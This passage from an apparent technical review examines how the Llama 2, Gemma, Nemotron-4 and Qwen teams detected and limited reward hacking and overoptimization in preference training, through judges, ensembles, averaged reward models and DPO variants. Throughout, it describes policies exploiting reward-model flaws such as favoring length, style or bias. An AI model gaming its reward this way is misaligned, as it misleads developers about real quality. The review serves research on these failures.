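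### Three checks on the reward model

Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and they describe three safeguards.

The first check was a separate, more general reward model, trained on various public preference datasets. If Llama 2-Chat had been exploiting flaws in Meta's own reward models, its scores on those models should have kept rising while its scores on the general one stalled or fell. The team had "not yet observed any such divergence" and guessed that retraining in rounds might be preventing it. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues gives that guess some support.

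The absence of divergence is reassuring but weak evidence against reward hacking. Meta's reward models were also trained partly on public preference data, so they and the second model probably shared some errors. The second model may also have scored Llama 2-Chat's responses inaccurately. Two public reward models that Meta tested agreed with its annotators on only 52.8 and 53.8 percent of helpfulness pairs, barely better than guessing, though neither was used for this check. Touvron and colleagues publish no scores from the second model, so readers can't tell how large a divergence it could have detected.

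A second reward model can also be used in training, rather than to check it. Wolf and colleagues tried rewarding the policy with the lowest score that any of the successive reward models gave a response. With their larger, 160-million-parameter reward models, this did nearly as well as their best arrangement by the fourth round. Meta's approach has the advantage that the policy never trains against the model that checks it.

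The second safeguard was a calibration study that compared reward scores with human ratings. Three annotators rated the quality of each response on a 7-point scale, and the average reward score rose with their rating for both helpfulness and safety. This was worth checking because selecting models by average reward requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and the ranking loss doesn't ensure that.

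A reward model can be calibrated on average and still give high scores to some hacked responses that people rate low. If only a few in a hundred responses are like that, the averages barely change. Touvron and colleagues also do not say which version of the model wrote the rated responses. If it was an early one, the study would not cover habits that later versions learned from the reward.

As a third safeguard, the team sampled from both the new and previous versions in the next round of annotation. Annotators were already comparing pairs of responses, so the team could compare the two versions without extra annotation work, on prompts that neither had seen. This is probably the strongest of the three checks because people judged both versions on the same prompts. But it could reveal a lost skill, such as rhyming, only if enough annotators happened to ask for it, and the paper doesn't include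 the results.

One human measure covers successive versions, but only for safety. Red teamers counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating response from the 7B model, and the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and refinement. On average, each new candidate also rejected 90 percent of the prompts that had worked against the previous release.

### Three judges of Llama 2-Chat

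Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with OpenAI's ChatGPT using three kinds of judge.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | 1,586 for safety, 584 for helpfulness | Ahead on both after V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same prompts | A smaller lead, but above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters, three per prompt | 1,917 single-turn, 2,256 multi-turn | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses (70B model) |

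Touvron and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge because they suspected that their own reward models might favor Llama 2-Chat. They randomly swapped the order of the two responses, since a judge may prefer whichever comes first.

Much of the gap between the win rates of above 60 percent with GPT-4 as judge and 36 percent with human raters comes from the handling of ties. For the GPT-4 results at the start of the paper, the team removed ties and divided wins by wins plus losses. The same calculation on the human results gives 36 / (36 + 32.5), or about 53 percent. If the team calculated the win rates for successive versions in the same way, the gap shrinks from more than 24 points to more than 7.

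Llama 2-Chat's 3.5-point lead over ChatGPT in human ratings is small and depends on the setup. Raters first saw ChatGPT responses produced with Llama 2-Chat's system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. When the team repeated the evaluation without giving ChatGPT a system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36 to 44 percent, a gain more than twice the original lead. On single-turn prompts it reached nearly 49 percent.

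The raters also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across model comparisons, and the ChatGPT comparison was at the lower end. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.92 for the safety ratings of Llama 2-Chat, which used about 2,000 adversarial prompts and a more concrete question. Small declines in helpfulness would therefore have been much harder to detect than small declines in safety.

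Human raters can also be swayed by habits a policy may learn from a reward model. On factual questions, the team found cases where both models answered correctly and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward that style, and human raters would then judge the policy to have improved. The team found no trend in win rate with word count, but it counted the prompt and response together, so raters may still have favored the longer of two answers.

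### What the comparison leaves open

Reward hacking would produce the pattern in the table, where the policy does best with the model that supplied its reward and less well with independent judges. Other causes would produce it too. Meta's reward models were trained on the judgments of annotators who followed Meta's guidelines, so they may favor the kind of answer Meta wanted. They were also trained on few or no ChatGPT responses and may underrate them. Either bias would inflate the win rate even without reward hacking.

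The comparison between GPT-4 and the human raters is even harder to interpret, because the two evaluations differed in more than the judge. The human evaluation used different prompts, more than half of them multi-turn, and included no coding prompts. It asked raters only which response was better, meaning helpful while also safe and honest, whereas the automatic evaluation had separate prompts for safety and helpfulness. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two results.

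A comparison with ChatGPT also shows only how good the final model was, not whether an earlier checkpoint was better. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their PPO runs, a policy that moves twice as far from its starting point as the best distance still keeps 61 percent of the greatest possible gain in gold score, so it could easily beat a competitor despite substantial overoptimization. The favorable judgments from GPT-4 and the human raters make a collapse like the one in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' simulation very unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate loss.

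To detect a moderate loss, a developer would have to hold the prompts and the judge fixed, compare checkpoints from a single training run, and look for a point where the reward kept rising but human preference did not. Frick and colleagues used a similarly controlled comparison, varying only the reward model between the policies that people voted on. Meta already had part of the necessary data from its weekly annotation batches, in which the same annotators compared successive versions on the same prompts. If Meta had published the win rates from those comparisons alongside the reward scores, outsiders could have checked directly whether the two rose together.

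## Gemma (2024 to 2026): an automatic judge, a larger reward model and averaged weights

Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of open-weight models, built with research and technology from the company's closed Gemini models. The first generation came out in early 2024 in two sizes, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Its post-training followed the usual order of supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on human preference pairs, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Gemma* (2024) mentions reward hacking and describes a step the team took against it. The post-training chapters of the next two reports describe other relevant measures without using the term, and the fourth report doesn't discuss rewards.

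### A judge outside the training loop

The Gemma team used a high-capacity model as an automatic rater to tune the hyperparameters (training settings) of the reinforcement learning stage and "additionally mitigate reward hacking". The rater compared the policy's responses side by side with those of baseline models. The team says little more about this step, except that it resembled how they had chosen data for supervised fine-tuning.

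For that earlier stage, the Gemma team had the new model and a baseline answer the same held-out prompts. They shuffled the answers and had a larger model choose the better one in each pair, reasoning step by step and following written rubrics. Separate sets of prompts tested skills such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety.

An outside judge is useful because the reward model's own score is a poor guide to training settings. Lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, lets the policy move further from its starting point and usually raises its reward, so a team that tuned β by reward would tend to choose the lightest penalty it tried. A judge outside the reward can detect a peak in true quality like the one Gao and colleagues found, because the policy's win rate against a fixed baseline will rise and then drop as the policy moves further from its starting point. Since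 the policy trains only on the reward model's scores, training doesn't push it toward responses that the judge happens to overrate.

The judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the reward model. If its mistakes favor neither the new policy nor the baseline, they only shrink the measured difference between the two. Suppose people would prefer the new policy 60 percent of the time. A judge that agrees with people 58.6 percent of the time, as GPT-4 did on Meta's helpfulness pairs, would prefer the new policy 51.7 percent of the time (0.586 × 0.6 + 0.414 × 0.4). Telling that apart from an even split would take about 3,200 prompts, which is expensive with human raters but cheap with a model.

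More prompts don't help with mistakes that the judge shares with the reward model. Suppose the two scores break down as follows:

reward = quality + shared error + reward model's own error

judge's score = quality + shared error + judge's own error

If quality, shared error and each model's own error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting responses whose reward is 3 points higher adds, on average, 1 point of quality, 1 point of shared error and 1 point of the reward model's own error. The judge's score rises by 2 points, twice the real improvement. If further training lowered quality by half a point and added another point of shared error, the judge's score would still rise. Length and style are likely sources of shared error, because large chat models, like reward models, usually learn from human preferences.

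A team that repeatedly picks the run the judge scores highest is also optimizing against the judge, but only weakly, because picking one run out of 20 applies far less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning does.

Google doesn't identify the judge or the baselines and doesn't publish the win rates, so readers can't tell whether the judge ever rejected a setting that the reward model favored. Gemma's supervised training data also included synthetic responses. If a model from the judge's family wrote them, the judge would probably favor the style that the policy learned from them.

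### Human ratings of the release candidates

Human raters compared what the Gemma team calls final release candidates with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. They used about 1,000 prompts for instruction following and about 400 for safety. The table gives the win rate in percent, with ties counted as half a win. Version 1.1 is an update the team later added to the report.

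| Gemma model | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, version 1.0 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
| 7B, version 1.1 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| 2B, version 1.0 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
| 2B, version 1.1 | 45.0 | 60.1 |

The team doesn't say it used these results to make any decisions. Both versions of the 2B model lost to Mistral on instruction following, which is unsurprising because Mistral is more than three times as large. Google released both, so beating Mistral was not a condition of release. The team also doesn't report human ratings of candidates it rejected.

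The difference between versions is more informative. On instruction following, the 7B model gained 9.5 points against the same opponent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (49.6 to 53.8 and 59.3 to 63.0) don't overlap. The team doesn't explain what it changed. It also didn't publish the automatic judge's win rates for both versions, so readers can't check whether those rates reflect the improvement that people clearly noticed.

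### A reward model ten times the size of the policy

The next generation came in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a new reward model that is "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and more focused on multi-turn conversations. Taken literally for each size, that would mean reward models of roughly 20, 90 and 270 billion parameters, but the report doesn't give their sizes. It also doesn't say that the team chose a larger reward model to prevent reward hacking.

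There is decent evidence that a larger reward model would help. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models raised the peak in true quality and that a larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, so the reward model's absolute size probably matters more than its size relative to the policy. The 2B Gemma model may therefore have benefited most from the change if it shared a reward model with the larger Gemma models, but the team doesn't say whether it did.

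A larger reward model learns its labels more accurately, including the annotators' mistakes. In that experiment, the labels were correct by definition, so learning them better always brought the proxy closer to the truth. With human labels, the model will also learn more precisely that annotators like long answers or a confident tone. In *It Takes Two*, improving the reward model stopped helping after a point.

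The Gemma 2 team published ablations, which compare models that differ in one design choice, but none tests the reward model. In one, training a 2B model to imitate a larger model's predictions (distillation) raised its average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The team even reported a half-point difference from using a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which the network relates words to one another. Other ablations cover the network's depth, its attention window and the formatting of prompts.

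Human raters preferred the new generation. They held conversations based on 500 scenarios, with an average of 8.4 user turns, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 3.32, and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B averaged 3.64. A reward model focused on longer conversations should produce this kind of improvement, but the team had also introduced distillation, new training data and model averaging, so the ratings don't isolate the reward model's contribution.

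On Chatbot Arena, where people judge models' answers, Gemma 2 27B scored 1218, just above the 1206 of Meta's larger Llama 3 70B. This human check took place outside the training loop but was not entirely separate from it, because the post-training data included user prompts, without the answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection released by the group behind the Arena. The model was therefore trained on requests similar to those used to judge it.

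### Averaging scores, reward models or policies

Google made Gemma 2's final models by averaging the weights of models obtained after each phase of post-training and of models from runs of the whole procedure with different hyperparameters. Meta also averaged models at each stage of Llama 3's preference training. Averaging policies is different from averaging reward models, which Google did for Gemma 3, and from averaging the scores of several reward models, which is called an ensemble.

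In an ensemble, M separately trained reward models each score the same response, and a rule combines the scores:

ensemble score = ( r₁(x, y) + … + r_M(x, y) ) / M

The developer has to run all M models on every response during training, but disagreement among them can be a sign that a response is unlike anything in their training data.

Averaging reward models' weights, a method known as WARM (weight-averaged reward models), happens before any scoring. Each parameter of the new model is the mean of the corresponding parameters in the M models:

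θ = ( θ₁ + … + θ_M ) / M

The developer then scores responses with the averaged model alone, which takes only as much compute as running a single reward model. The developer can no longer see disagreement between the original models.

Averaging models' parameters gives a different result from averaging their outputs because a neural network multiplies its parameters together. Take a toy network with two parameters, u and v, that outputs u · v · x. One copy has u = 1 and v = 2, and another has u = 2 and v = 1. Both output 2x, so an ensemble of them does too. Averaging their parameters gives u = v = 1.5 and an output of 2.25x, which is close. A third copy with u = −1 and v = −2 also outputs 2x, but averaging its parameters with those of the first copy gives zero. Weight averaging therefore works only if the models' parameters are still compatible, which developers try to ensure by fine-tuning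 all the copies from the same pretrained model.

When developers average policies, they apply the same formula to the models that write the responses. Each policy has already finished training, so the reward plays no part in this step. Averaging may weaken a bad behavior that only one run learned, but it will probably keep one that every run learned by exploiting the same flaw in a shared reward model.

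A plausible reason for Google to prefer averaged reward models to an ensemble is that they need fewer computing resources. Scoring the policy's responses with five reward models, each ten times its size, would require 50 times the policy's parameters.

### Experiments on ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, compared different rules for combining the scores. Besides the mean, they tried the lowest score in the ensemble, which they call worst-case optimization, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization:

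mean score − λ · (variance of the scores)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses these ensembles for comparison, following the original recommendations of five reward models and a λ of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01.

The table shows how the rules behave with invented scores from five reward models:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty, λ = 0.1 |
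|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Exploits a flaw in one reward model | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Exploits a flaw in all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If only one reward model has the flaw, the mean still slightly favors the bad response, while the other two rules favor the sound one. A penalty with λ = 0.01 would be too weak, because the penalized score would be 1.96. If all five models have the flaw, none of the rules helps.

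Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation like Gao and colleagues', with a gold reward model. They also ran a version with 25 percent label noise to imitate inconsistent human annotators. With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70 percent. With PPO, these two rules always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

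*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different rewards once a policy had trained against one of them. Ensembles did better than single reward models but didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the reward models in an ensemble made similar errors.

The two studies differ mostly in the kind of error each could contain. In the simulation, the gold model that labeled the training data also measured quality later, so the reward models could not all inherit an error from their labels. Their mistakes came largely from small size, limited data and random noise. These mistakes differ between models, so an ensemble can catch them. Human preference data may consistently favor something like length, and every model trained on it will learn that bias. Eisenstein and colleagues' result is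 therefore probably the better guide for a company training on human labels.

They also found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. WARM has to use the second, less diverse kind, because separately pretrained models generally don't have compatible parameters to average.

### Experiments on averaged reward models

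Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *WARM*. They argue that the models learn the same general features of a good response but memorize different noise, so averaging keeps the shared features and reduces the noise. In their text summarization experiments, a policy trained against an averaged reward model had a win rate of 79.4 percent against one trained with a single reward model, a large improvement on one fairly narrow task. Ramé is a core contributor to Gemma 4, so Google's use of the method is not independent confirmation that it works.

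A later test of WARM, in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), was less favorable. The paper studies how reinforcement learning from human feedback can amplify biases in a policy's responses, and it also tests two other reward models meant to resist reward hacking. InfoRM filters out irrelevant information during reward model training. RRM adds constructed preference pairs so that the reward model learns to tell real quality from superficial features.

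When the researchers trained policies with PPO, the share of biased responses rose with all three reward models, but much faster with WARM than with the other two. With best-of-n sampling, this share and the win rate rose together, almost identically for all three. The researchers attribute the best-of-n result to the reward models, which all scored biased responses above unbiased ones.

This is the shared flaw in the last row of the table above. Averaging keeps what the reward models have in common, which here included the bias. The same would apply to an outside judge that shared the bias, although the experiment tested only reward models.

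Other researchers have tried to keep the benefits of an ensemble with less computation. A baseline in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses one reward model with several output heads, separate final layers that each give a score. The spread between the scores indicates how uncertain the model is, and training takes the lowest score into account. Because the heads share the rest of the network, they probably share more errors than separate models would.

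### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the team trained the policy with improved versions of three methods developed at Google. BOND trains a policy to produce the kind of response that best-of-n sampling would select, without drawing n responses each time. WARM averages reward models, and WARP averages policies. The team doesn't say how it improved the methods or how many models it averaged.

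The policy received rewards from three sources: averaged reward models trained on human feedback for general quality, the results of running generated code for programming, and known answers for mathematics. A post on Google's developer blog, *Introducing Gemma 3*, lists the same three kinds of reinforcement learning and adds distillation from a larger model as a fourth component.

The move to rewards based on automatic checks probably did more than weight averaging to limit the exploitation of learned reward models, at least in mathematics and coding. A program that compares an answer with the known solution does not favor a particular length or tone, though policies can exploit flaws in checkers too. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the 27B model's score rose from 55.6 to 89.0 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 20.4 to 29.7 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Distillation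 from a stronger teacher could account for some or all of these gains.

On Chatbot Arena, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338 in preliminary results, and Gemma 2 27B scored 1220. Under the Elo formula, Gemma 3 would be expected to win about 66 percent of matchups between the two. The team's ablations cover attention, long documents, teacher size and image processing. As with Gemma 2, none compares reward models, so there is no measurement of how much weight averaging contributed to the released model.

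*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. The team describes their post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with the addition of a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report doesn't mention reward models, reinforcement learning or reward hacking. The word "similar" suggests that Google still averaged reward models and used verifiable rewards, but the report doesn't confirm this.

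The human evidence is Arena scores for two of the models. As of June 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 and Gemma 3 27B scored 1366, which gives Gemma 4 an expected win rate of about 62 percent against Gemma 3. Gemma 3's score was 28 points higher than its preliminary 2025 score, so scores from different dates aren't directly comparable.

With thinking turned on, the 31B model scored 89.2 on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 20.8 for Gemma 3 27B. The team doesn't explain how it trained the thinking mode, so readers can't tell whether it rewarded the written reasoning itself or only the final answer.

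## Nemotron-4 and the first Qwen reports (2023 to 2024): overfitting in preference training

The Llama 2 and Gemma teams trained their policies on scores from a reward model, whose errors could mislead the policies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, without a reward model in the training loop. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) nevertheless describes a similar problem with DPO. The developers call it overfitting and never use the term "reward hacking" in the alignment chapter.

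The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes training the policy with DPO for one pass over 160,000 preference pairs. The probabilities that the policy gave to the preferred and rejected responses both fell steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the preferred responses were good. After long enough training the policy overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark "usually comes with the degradation of other metrics". For example, scores rose on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions graded by GPT-4 Turbo, but fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

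This is closer to overoptimization than to overfitting, because the policy improved on a conversation test but got worse at something else. NVIDIA reports the trade-off but publishes no likelihood curves and no figures for its size.

### How the policy's own likelihood ratio acts as the reward

DPO still has a reward, but it is implicit in the loss and computed from the policy's own probabilities. The reward is r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π₀ is the starting model. Training widens the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that π₀ never changes, so lowering the loss amounts to raising β log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ). That quantity can grow without limit as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, even if the preferred response also becomes less likely.

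The paper illustrates this with a starting model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The table gives the DPO loss for two possible policies, with β = 1.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Gives the preferred response twice as often | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
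| Gives the preferred response half as often and almost never gives the rejected one | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.02 |

The policy in the last row has by far the lowest loss, but it gives the good answer less often than the starting model did. About 80 percent of its probability is now on responses outside the pair, which no annotator has judged. Cho and colleagues also found a shift toward such responses in experiments. This shift explains how a policy can overoptimize without a separate reward model. The implicit reward on the training pairs keeps rising, but the changes that raise it can make the policy's output worse.

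The weight β determines how far this goes. The pressure from each pair fades as β times the gap in log ratios grows, falling to a fifth of its initial strength when that product reaches about 2.2. NVIDIA searched for its KL coefficient between 0.0003 and 0.003. If this coefficient is the β above, then even at 0.003 the gap would have to exceed 700 before the pressure dropped that much, which is nearly 3 units per token for a 250-token response. With so light a penalty, it isn't surprising that the likelihoods kept falling.

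### The added supervised loss

NVIDIA tried to limit the fall by adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response:

DPO loss − α log π(y⁺|x)

The second term penalizes the policy directly when the preferred response becomes unlikely. The developers considered this especially useful because other models had written the responses in the pairs, so the policy could easily drift away from those responses. For prompts without a known answer, they used a reward model to keep only pairs with a good preferred response, since the second term would otherwise teach the policy to imitate poor responses.

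Cho and colleagues show that the weight α is hard to set. The total upward pressure on the preferred response's log-likelihood is

β · σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ) + α

The first term shrinks toward zero as the gap widens, while α stays constant, so the supervised loss gradually dominates. In their example, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, a weight of 1 did, and a weight of 10 moved the policy far from its starting model. They were promoting a rival method that limits the influence of the rejected response, but the algebra doesn't depend on that method.

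NVIDIA searched for α, the weight on the supervised term, between 0.00001 and 0.001. At the start of training, the DPO term contributes β/2, or between 0.00015 and 0.0015 over the range of β searched. The supervised term could therefore have been from under 1 percent of the DPO term to nearly seven times as large. NVIDIA does not report the values it chose or the results of a run without the supervised term, so the term's effect on Nemotron-4 is unknown.

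### A controlled study of likelihood

The added loss rests on the assumption that a falling likelihood for good responses is harmful. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and a hinge loss. IPO pushes the gap in log ratios between the preferred and rejected responses toward a fixed target, while the hinge loss stops pushing once that gap reaches a set margin. The researchers tried six settings for each method, on a public dataset of 62,600 pairs and a private one of more than 100,000.

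The quality test compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models. A reward model that led the RewardBench benchmark scored both answers, and the win probability was the sigmoid of the difference between the scores.

Neither a higher likelihood for preferred responses nor a wider likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses reliably raised win probability. The best results came at intermediate likelihoods. A quadratic curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with 24 percent less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26 percent less for the larger one. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, so these figures alone don't prove there is a peak, but the training curves also suggest one. For DPO and IPO, excessively wide gaps coincided with a decline in win probability after about 1,000 steps,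 roughly halfway through the public dataset.

Shi and colleagues also tested the kind of supervised loss that NVIDIA added and Meta used for Llama 3.1, combining three values of β with four weights for the loss. When the loss barely changed the likelihood of the preferred responses, it also barely changed the win probability, but when it raised the likelihood, it could raise it too far. They conclude that the loss regulates likelihood but does not protect against overoptimization.

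These results also suggest a reason for the trade-off that NVIDIA saw. Models that kept a high likelihood for preferred responses did better on two sets of factual questions, while a slightly lower likelihood gave more varied output and, early in training, a higher win probability. A policy whose likelihood for preferred responses fell slightly could therefore gain on a conversation benchmark and lose on a knowledge test. NVIDIA did not investigate the cause, so this is only a plausible explanation.

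The most useful finding is a warning sign that developers can check without a judge. The researchers tracked the entropy of the policy's ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the ten have similar probabilities. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, the warning was a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability. The study's weakness is that it measures quality with a reward model, which may overrate some of the responses that training favors.

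### The reward model behind the pairs

The DPO loss doesn't include a reward model, but NVIDIA used one to filter the training data and, in later versions, to label it. NVIDIA built it from the Nemotron-4 base model and trained it on HelpSteer2, a public set of 10,000 human-annotated examples. Most developers train a reward model to rank pairs of responses, but this one rates each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then combines the five ratings into one score with a weighted sum.

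The developers say that this design better separates helpfulness from irrelevant features, such as the length of an unhelpful response. This is the closest they come to discussing reward hacking. Their reasoning is sound, because a separate verbosity rating lets the developer control how much length counts. However, they do not compare the design with a ranking model trained on the same data. Their evidence is a score of 92.0 on RewardBench, the highest at the time, but Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, RewardBench scores poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. NVIDIA did publish the reward model itself, so outsiders can look for responses that it overrates, which they can't do for Llama 2 or Gemma.

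Over 98 percent of the data for Nemotron-4's supervised and preference training was synthetic. Several intermediate models wrote responses to each prompt. Where an answer was known or a program could check the response, NVIDIA paired a correct response with an incorrect one. For other prompts, NVIDIA at first had a language model choose between two responses, and kept a pair only if the model made the same choice with the order swapped. NVIDIA later replaced the language model with the reward model, which scored 0.87 on RewardBench's hardest chat category, while the language model scored 0.54.

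NVIDIA also aligned Nemotron-4 in rounds, while pretraining was still under way. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an existing open-weight model, generated the data for aligning an early checkpoint. The aligned checkpoint outperformed Mixtral and generated better data for aligning a later checkpoint. Meta collected new human preferences on each version's responses, whereas NVIDIA describes generating new responses but using the same 10,000 human-annotated examples throughout. If the reward model became less accurate on the responses of newer policies, these rounds would not have corrected it.

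### Reward-aware preference optimization

DPO uses only the order of two responses. NVIDIA noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones, while others were far worse. DPO tries to push both kinds down as far as possible, so the policy unlearns good responses that happened to come second. The developers therefore wrote a new loss, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which makes the policy's implicit reward gap match the gap that the reward model gives:

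a = β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) )

b = η ( r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻) )

loss = σ(b) log( σ(b) / σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) log( (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)) )

Here r* is the reward model's score and η is a scaling factor, which NVIDIA set to 1. The loss is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. As b grows, σ(b) approaches 1 and the loss approaches −log σ(a), which is the DPO loss, so DPO treats every preferred response as infinitely better than the rejected one.

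The table compares the two losses for a pair with nearly equal scores (b = 0.4) and a pair with very different ones (b = 3).

| Policy's implicit gap a | DPO loss, any pair | RPO loss, b = 0.4 | RPO loss, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0 |

For the near-tie, DPO keeps widening the gap past 0.4, while RPO pushes it back. RPO therefore removes the incentive to widen the gap forever, but it also makes the policy depend more on the reward model. While DPO can inherit a wrong ranking from the reward model, RPO can also inherit a wrong score difference when the ranking is right. If the reward model greatly overrates a response, the target gap will be large and the policy will learn to match it. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) later presented the approach as a unified framework for alignment methods.

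NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, starting from the DPO checkpoint. Each round used the previous round's checkpoint as the new reference policy π₀, so the KL penalty limited drift within each round but not across all three.

### Choosing and rating the released version

NVIDIA publishes benchmark scores measured after each stage. IFEval measures whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. GSM8K contains school math problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

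| Benchmark | Supervised | DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report states that RPO "boosts all metrics uniformly". That is true relative to the DPO checkpoint, but MT-Bench fell in the last round and HumanEval fell in the second. Both drops are small enough to be noise, and HumanEval has only 164 problems. MMLU held steady, so the trade-off seen in earlier DPO runs did not reappear. The new loss may not be the reason, because RPO also used nearly twice as many pairs, with a looser quality filter. This change in data could also explain much of the jump on IFEval.

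In the human evaluation, trained annotators rated responses to 136 prompts, with the order of the models shuffled. Nemotron-4 beat GPT-4 in 28.19 percent of ratings, tied in 46.57 percent and lost in 25.24 percent. These percentages are consistent with 408 ratings, or three per prompt, with 115 wins and 103 losses. Chance could easily produce a lead of 12.

Annotators also judged length, the feature that policies most often learn to exploit. They found 20.10 percent of Nemotron-4's responses too long, compared with 25.74 percent of GPT-4's. This is some evidence against severe padding. A comparison with the supervised checkpoint would have been more informative because it could have shown whether preference training made the responses longer.

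### Qwen (2023): a reward model tested on the trained policy

Alibaba trained its first Qwen models with the older method of a reward model and PPO. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the team first trained the reward model on a large set of comparisons, then fine-tuned it on human judgments of responses from Qwen models of different sizes. The team then measured the reward model's accuracy on two of its own test sets, one with responses from Qwen before reinforcement learning and one that included responses from Qwen after it.

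| Model | Responses before reinforcement learning | Set including responses after it |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage only | 62.68 | 61.62 |
| Final reward model | 74.78 | 69.71 |

The final reward model was 5 points less accurate on the set that included the trained policy's responses. This comes close to measuring what the Llama 2 paper only asserted, that reward models lose accuracy as the policy changes. The first-stage model lost only 1 point between the same two sets, so the second set was probably not much harder in itself. However, the two sets may have differed in their prompts or in their share of near-ties. The team does not comment on the gap or say whether the later responses came from a policy trained against this reward model.

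The Qwen team called accuracy an important but not exclusive measure of a reward model, and later evidence supports that caution. *RewardBench 2* (2025) ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same 8-billion-parameter policy, with β = 0.05. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts. Qwen's reward model started from a pretrained Qwen model of the same size as the policy, which avoids the first mismatch.

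For PPO, the team set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.04, several times the weights Meta used for Llama 2, although differences in reward scale make the weights hard to compare. It justified restricting sampling to the more probable tokens on the grounds that reward rose faster and ended higher. Higher reward is a weak reason to prefer a setting, as it was when Meta used reward to choose among candidates.

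The main side effect the team discusses is the alignment tax, the loss of performance on other tasks during preference training. The team reports that the KL penalty was enough to counter this except in coding and mathematics, so it mixed training on pretraining data into PPO. Too much weight on that data held back learning from the reward model, and too little had only a marginal effect. The report gives no figures for these effects. When three annotators ranked responses to 300 Chinese instructions, the 14B model did better after reinforcement learning than before. The report does not mention reward hacking in its account of reward modeling, PPO and evaluation.

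### Qwen2 (2024): the reward model picks the pairs

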